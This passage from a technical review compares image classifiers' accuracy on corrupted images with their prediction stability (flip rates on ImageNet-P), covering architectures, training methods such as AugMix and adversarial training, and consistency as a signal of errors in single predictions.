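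Between AlexNet and the fine-tuned ResNet-152, anchor accuracy rises by 35 points while the drop shrinks by less than three points. Shankar and colleagues therefore reasonably write that better accuracy doesn't remove the problem. But the share of correct predictions lost falls from 35% to 17%, so the more accurate network is about half as likely to lose a correct prediction.

The drop in accuracy is more useful for estimating how many frames a system will get wrong, while the share of correct predictions retained is more useful for judging how far to trust a correct prediction. The drop alone is a poor measure of stability because a weak network has few correct predictions to lose, which keeps its drop small. Small differences on either measure mean little, since the test has only 1,109 anchors and each accuracy is uncertain by two or three points.

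### Larger networks and more training data

In 2019, several groups reported both mCE and mean flip rate for networks that were larger than ResNet-50 or trained on far more images. The table combines results from Hendrycks and Dietterich, Orhan, and *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019). "Width" is the number of channels in a ResNeXt's layers.

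| Network | Training pictures | mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.7% | 58.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | ImageNet | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | ImageNet | 66.4% | 46.9% |
| ResNeXt-101, width 8 | ImageNet | 66.6% | 46.1% |
| ResNeXt-101, width 8 | about 1 billion from Instagram, then ImageNet | 51.7% | 38.8% |
| ResNeXt-101, width 48 | about 1 billion from Instagram, then ImageNet | 45.7% | 27.8% |
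| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet | 47.5% | 27.2% |
| EfficientNet-L2, NoisyStudent | ImageNet and 300 million unlabelled | 30.0% | 14.2% |

The two scores have a rank correlation of 0.97 across these nine entries. Flip rate is more closely related to corruption accuracy here than to clean accuracy. DenseNet-121 makes more errors on clean photographs than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but does better on both robustness scores. ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-161 have the same clean error rate, 22.9%, but DenseNet-161 has a lower mCE and a much lower flip rate.

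Error on corrupted images (mCE) and flip rate can be highly correlated across models and still respond differently to training data and network size. Orhan compared a ResNeXt trained only on ImageNet with one of the same architecture that was also trained on Instagram pictures. The additional data reduced the mCE by 22% and the flip rate by 16%. Increasing the width from 8 to 48, with the same data, reduced the mCE by only 12% but the flip rate by 28%.

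Top-5 distance doesn't fit this pattern. It fell by 17% with the additional data and by 9% with the greater width, as the mCE did. A larger network seems to have stabilised the first label more than the order of the labels ranked below it. There was one network for each combination, so this is only suggestive.

NoisyStudent gives the best evidence that flips can fall faster than errors, because Xie and colleagues measured both on the same ImageNet-P frames. It raised EfficientNet-L2's accuracy on those frames from 80.4% to 85.2%, so errors fell by about a quarter, while the mean flip rate fell by almost half. A difference between benchmarks therefore can't explain why flips fell faster.

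The training procedure probably explains this. A teacher network labels clean pictures, and a student network is trained to give the same labels to altered copies, including shifted ones. The student learns to match the teacher's label even when it is wrong. Some of these alterations overlap with the changes used in the test, which probably helped too.

Comparisons between papers need care because test resolution affects the results. Testing the ordinary EfficientNet-L2 at a resolution of 299 pixels instead of 224 lowered its mCE from 47.5% to 42.5% and its flip rate from 27.2% to 23.7%, without any change in training. These drops are larger than the differences between some neighbouring networks in the table.

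### Training methods

Different training methods for one architecture are a stronger test than a mixture of networks, because they keep size and downsampling the same. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, compared eight versions of ResNet-50:

| Training or design | Clean error | mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 80.6% | 57.2% |
| Random mixture of alterations | 23.6% | 76.1% | 52.2% |
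| Patches of uniform noise | 24.5% | 74.3% | 45.3% |
| Blur before downsampling | 23.0% | 73.4% | 51.2% |
| Stylised ImageNet | 27.2% | 73.3% | 55.0% |
| AutoAugment | 22.8% | 72.7% | 51.7% |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4% | 37.4% |
| AugMix and stylised ImageNet | 25.2% | 64.9% | 38.9% |

AutoAugment uses combinations of alterations selected by an automatic search. Stylised ImageNet adds training photographs repainted in the style of artworks, which makes texture a less reliable clue.

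The rank correlation between mCE and mean flip rate is about 0.69, well below the value for the seven architectures. Clean error correlates even more weakly with flip rate, at 0.31. Every method improved both robustness scores over ordinary training, but in very different proportions. Stylised ImageNet lowered the mCE by 7.3 points and the flip rate by only 2.2, while patches of noise lowered them by 6.3 and 11.9 points respectively. Adding stylised images to AugMix reduced errors further but slightly increased flips.

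Limiting the comparison to the six shared changes raises the correlation only slightly this time, to a little over 0.7. Under Gaussian noise, for example, the networks trained with noise patches and with AugMix made nearly the same number of errors, 67% and 65% of AlexNet's, but their flip rates were 32% and 46%. The noise in ImageNet-P is much fainter than in the error test, so a method may protect a network against faint noise but not strong noise.

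These figures also show how much a score can vary between training runs. The ordinary ResNet-50 has the same clean error as the one Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, but its mCE is 3.9 points higher and its flip rate is 0.8 points lower. Unlike the others, the blurred network came already trained, so comparing it with this baseline makes blur look more helpful on corrupted images than it does in Zhang's own results.

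AugMix was the most effective single method, and its training objective contains stability directly. For each photograph, the network computes three lists of probabilities: p for the original, and p₁ and p₂ for two altered blends. Training then minimises

L(p, y) + λ · JS(p; p₁; p₂),

where L is the usual penalty for a wrong label, y is the true label and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures disagreement. With M as the average of the three lists,

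JS = ⅓ [KL(p ‖ M) + KL(p₁ ‖ M) + KL(p₂ ‖ M)],

where KL measures how far a list is from the average. It is zero if all three lists are identical. The second term doesn't contain y, so it favours a repeated mistake over an inconsistent one, just as a flip count does.

Even so, adding the penalty reduced the error rate on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of ImageNet-C, from 13.1% with the blends alone to 11.2%. Training for agreement can therefore improve accuracy on corrupted images, although stability training did not do so in the earlier experiment. That experiment used only uniform noise and five passes through the data, whereas AugMix used a wide range of alterations and, on ImageNet, 180 passes.

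Erichson and colleagues extended the comparison in 2022 to ten versions of ResNet-50, including their own NoisyMix. NoisyMix combines AugMix's alterations and agreement penalty with added noise and with blends of two different training images. Some of their results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
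| CutMix | 78.6% | 41.0% | 58.6% |
| Mixup | 77.5% | 46.2% | 56.4% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 37.6% |
| NoisyMix | 77.6% | 52.3% | 28.5% |
| Adversarial training | 63.9% | 32.1% | 33.3% |

Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, raised accuracy on corrupted images by 7 points but lowered the flip rate by only 1.6 points. Compared with Mixup, AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images by only 2 more points but lowered the flip rate by 19 more. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, made the network more accurate on clean and corrupted images but not more stable.

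Adversarial training is the clearest exception to the idea that less accurate networks flip more often. It made the network less accurate on both clean and corrupted images but reduced its flip rate by more than 40%. The rank correlation between corruption accuracy and stability is 0.37 across all ten versions and 0.73 without the adversarially trained network. According to Erichson and colleagues, corruption accuracy fell because adversarial training protects against changes in fine detail, while many common corruptions, such as fog, alter the broad features of an image.

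Hendrycks and colleagues found the same pattern for stability on small images, but not for corruption. Averaged over four architectures, adversarial training cut the flip probability on CIFAR-10-P from 4.3% to 2.2% but raised the clean error rate from 5.4% to 17.3%. The error rate on corrupted images fell slightly, from 29.0% to 27.2%. AugMix had an even lower flip probability, 1.6%, with a clean error rate of 5.1%, so stability doesn't require such a loss of accuracy.

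Adversarial logit pairing, which had helped only some networks on video, also made predictions more stable. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with it on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset. Its mean flip probability was 41% lower than the ordinary network's, and its top-5 distance was 40% lower. They didn't report a corruption score for it. The method was designed to defend against attacks, but other researchers had already found ways around it, so its benefit for everyday perturbations didn't depend on the defence working.

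Most of the methods that sharply reduced flips either penalise disagreement between versions of an image or train the network to correctly label copies altered to mislead it. Methods that only add variety to the training images mostly improved corruption accuracy, though noise patches were the main exception. This suggests that the high correlation between accuracy and stability among ordinary networks partly reflects their similar training. That training did not directly reward stable labels, so stability improved mainly as a by-product of better features.

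### From models to single predictions

A correlation between accuracy and stability across models doesn't show that a model's stable predictions are more likely to be right. Suppose one model is 90% accurate and flips on 5% of images, and another is 80% accurate and flips on 10%. If each model flips at the same rate on images it gets right and images it gets wrong, the more accurate model is more stable, but flips don't help identify either model's errors. Conversely, two equally accurate models might flip only on images they get wrong, one often and the other rarely. A flip would then indicate an error in either model, even though accuracy can't explain the difference in their stability.

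*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* examined both levels in October 2026. It applied six mild changes, such as a two-degree rotation and light JPEG compression, to images from four datasets. Its consistency score combined the share of predicted labels that stayed the same with how little the network's confidence changed.

Across 16 combinations of four convolutional networks and four datasets, accuracy and this score had a correlation of 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.87. The relationship varied widely between datasets. The paper also tested three transformers on each dataset, and on CIFAR-10 all seven networks ranked in the same order by accuracy as by label stability. On OCTMNIST, the set of retinal scans, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about −0.1.

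Results on the retinal scans are further evidence that a much less accurate model can be just as stable. The four convolutional networks averaged about 63% accuracy on the scans and 86% on CIFAR-10. They kept their original prediction after about 92% of the changes to the scans and 91% of the changes to CIFAR-10 images. The small rotation left the scans unchanged, which raises the 92% figure, but the two rates are still almost equal without it.

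Many of the wrong labels on the scans were therefore stable, partly because the training and test sets had different class proportions. Normal scans made up 47% of the training images and scans showing drusen, one type of abnormality, only 8%, while the test set contained equal numbers of all four classes. A network biased toward the normal class can give the same wrong label under every small change. Correcting for the class proportions closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

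For single predictions, label stability helped indicate whether the prediction was correct, but less well than the network's confidence did. On the clean images from all four datasets, confidence scored 0.876 at ranking right predictions above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, and label stability alone scored 0.700. Among predictions made with at least 90% confidence, label stability scored 0.508, almost no better than chance.

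The paper explains this overlap with a simple inequality. Let γ be the lead of the top label's score over the runner-up's, and let Δ be the list of changes that a perturbation causes in all the scores. Another label can overtake the top one only if the changes close the gap, so a flip requires

γ ≤ |Δ_top| + max |Δ_other| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the overall size of the changes. If the lead is 6, the top score changes by 2 and no other score changes by more than 3, the label can't flip.

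Stability depends on the top class's lead over the runner-up and on how far the perturbation moves the scores. A prediction with a large lead is harder to flip and more likely to be right, but the network's confidence already reflects the lead. Stability can add information beyond confidence only if the scores move further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same lead. On clean images they barely did, and the size of the movement at a fixed lead scored 0.515 as a signal of errors.

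Stability was more useful when confidence was misleading. Consistency scored 0.83 at telling clean images from images altered by a weak adversarial attack, while confidence scored only 0.37. A score below 0.5 means the network tended to be more confident about the attacked images. Consistency also did better than the lead on images with added noise, but not on images with other kinds of corruption.

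Vision-language models show a similar link for individual answers. In the test by Rosenfeld and colleagues, answers that stayed the same under every mild change were correct more often than answers overall. This supports treating instability as a warning sign for an individual answer, but it doesn't imply that a more capable model will be more stable.

The evidence on size is mixed. *Same Answer, Different Representations* found that larger vision-language models were not generally more stable than smaller ones, but problems with its scoring method lowered the accuracy of the largest model, so this result isn't an ideal test of scale. In the data from Rosenfeld and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed fewer answers under rotation than the smaller 3B version, but LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older and weaker model, changed slightly fewer still. A wider ResNeXt uses all its extra capacity to process the image,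 whereas much of the extra capacity of a larger vision-language model may go into processing language, which would do little to stabilise its representation of the image.
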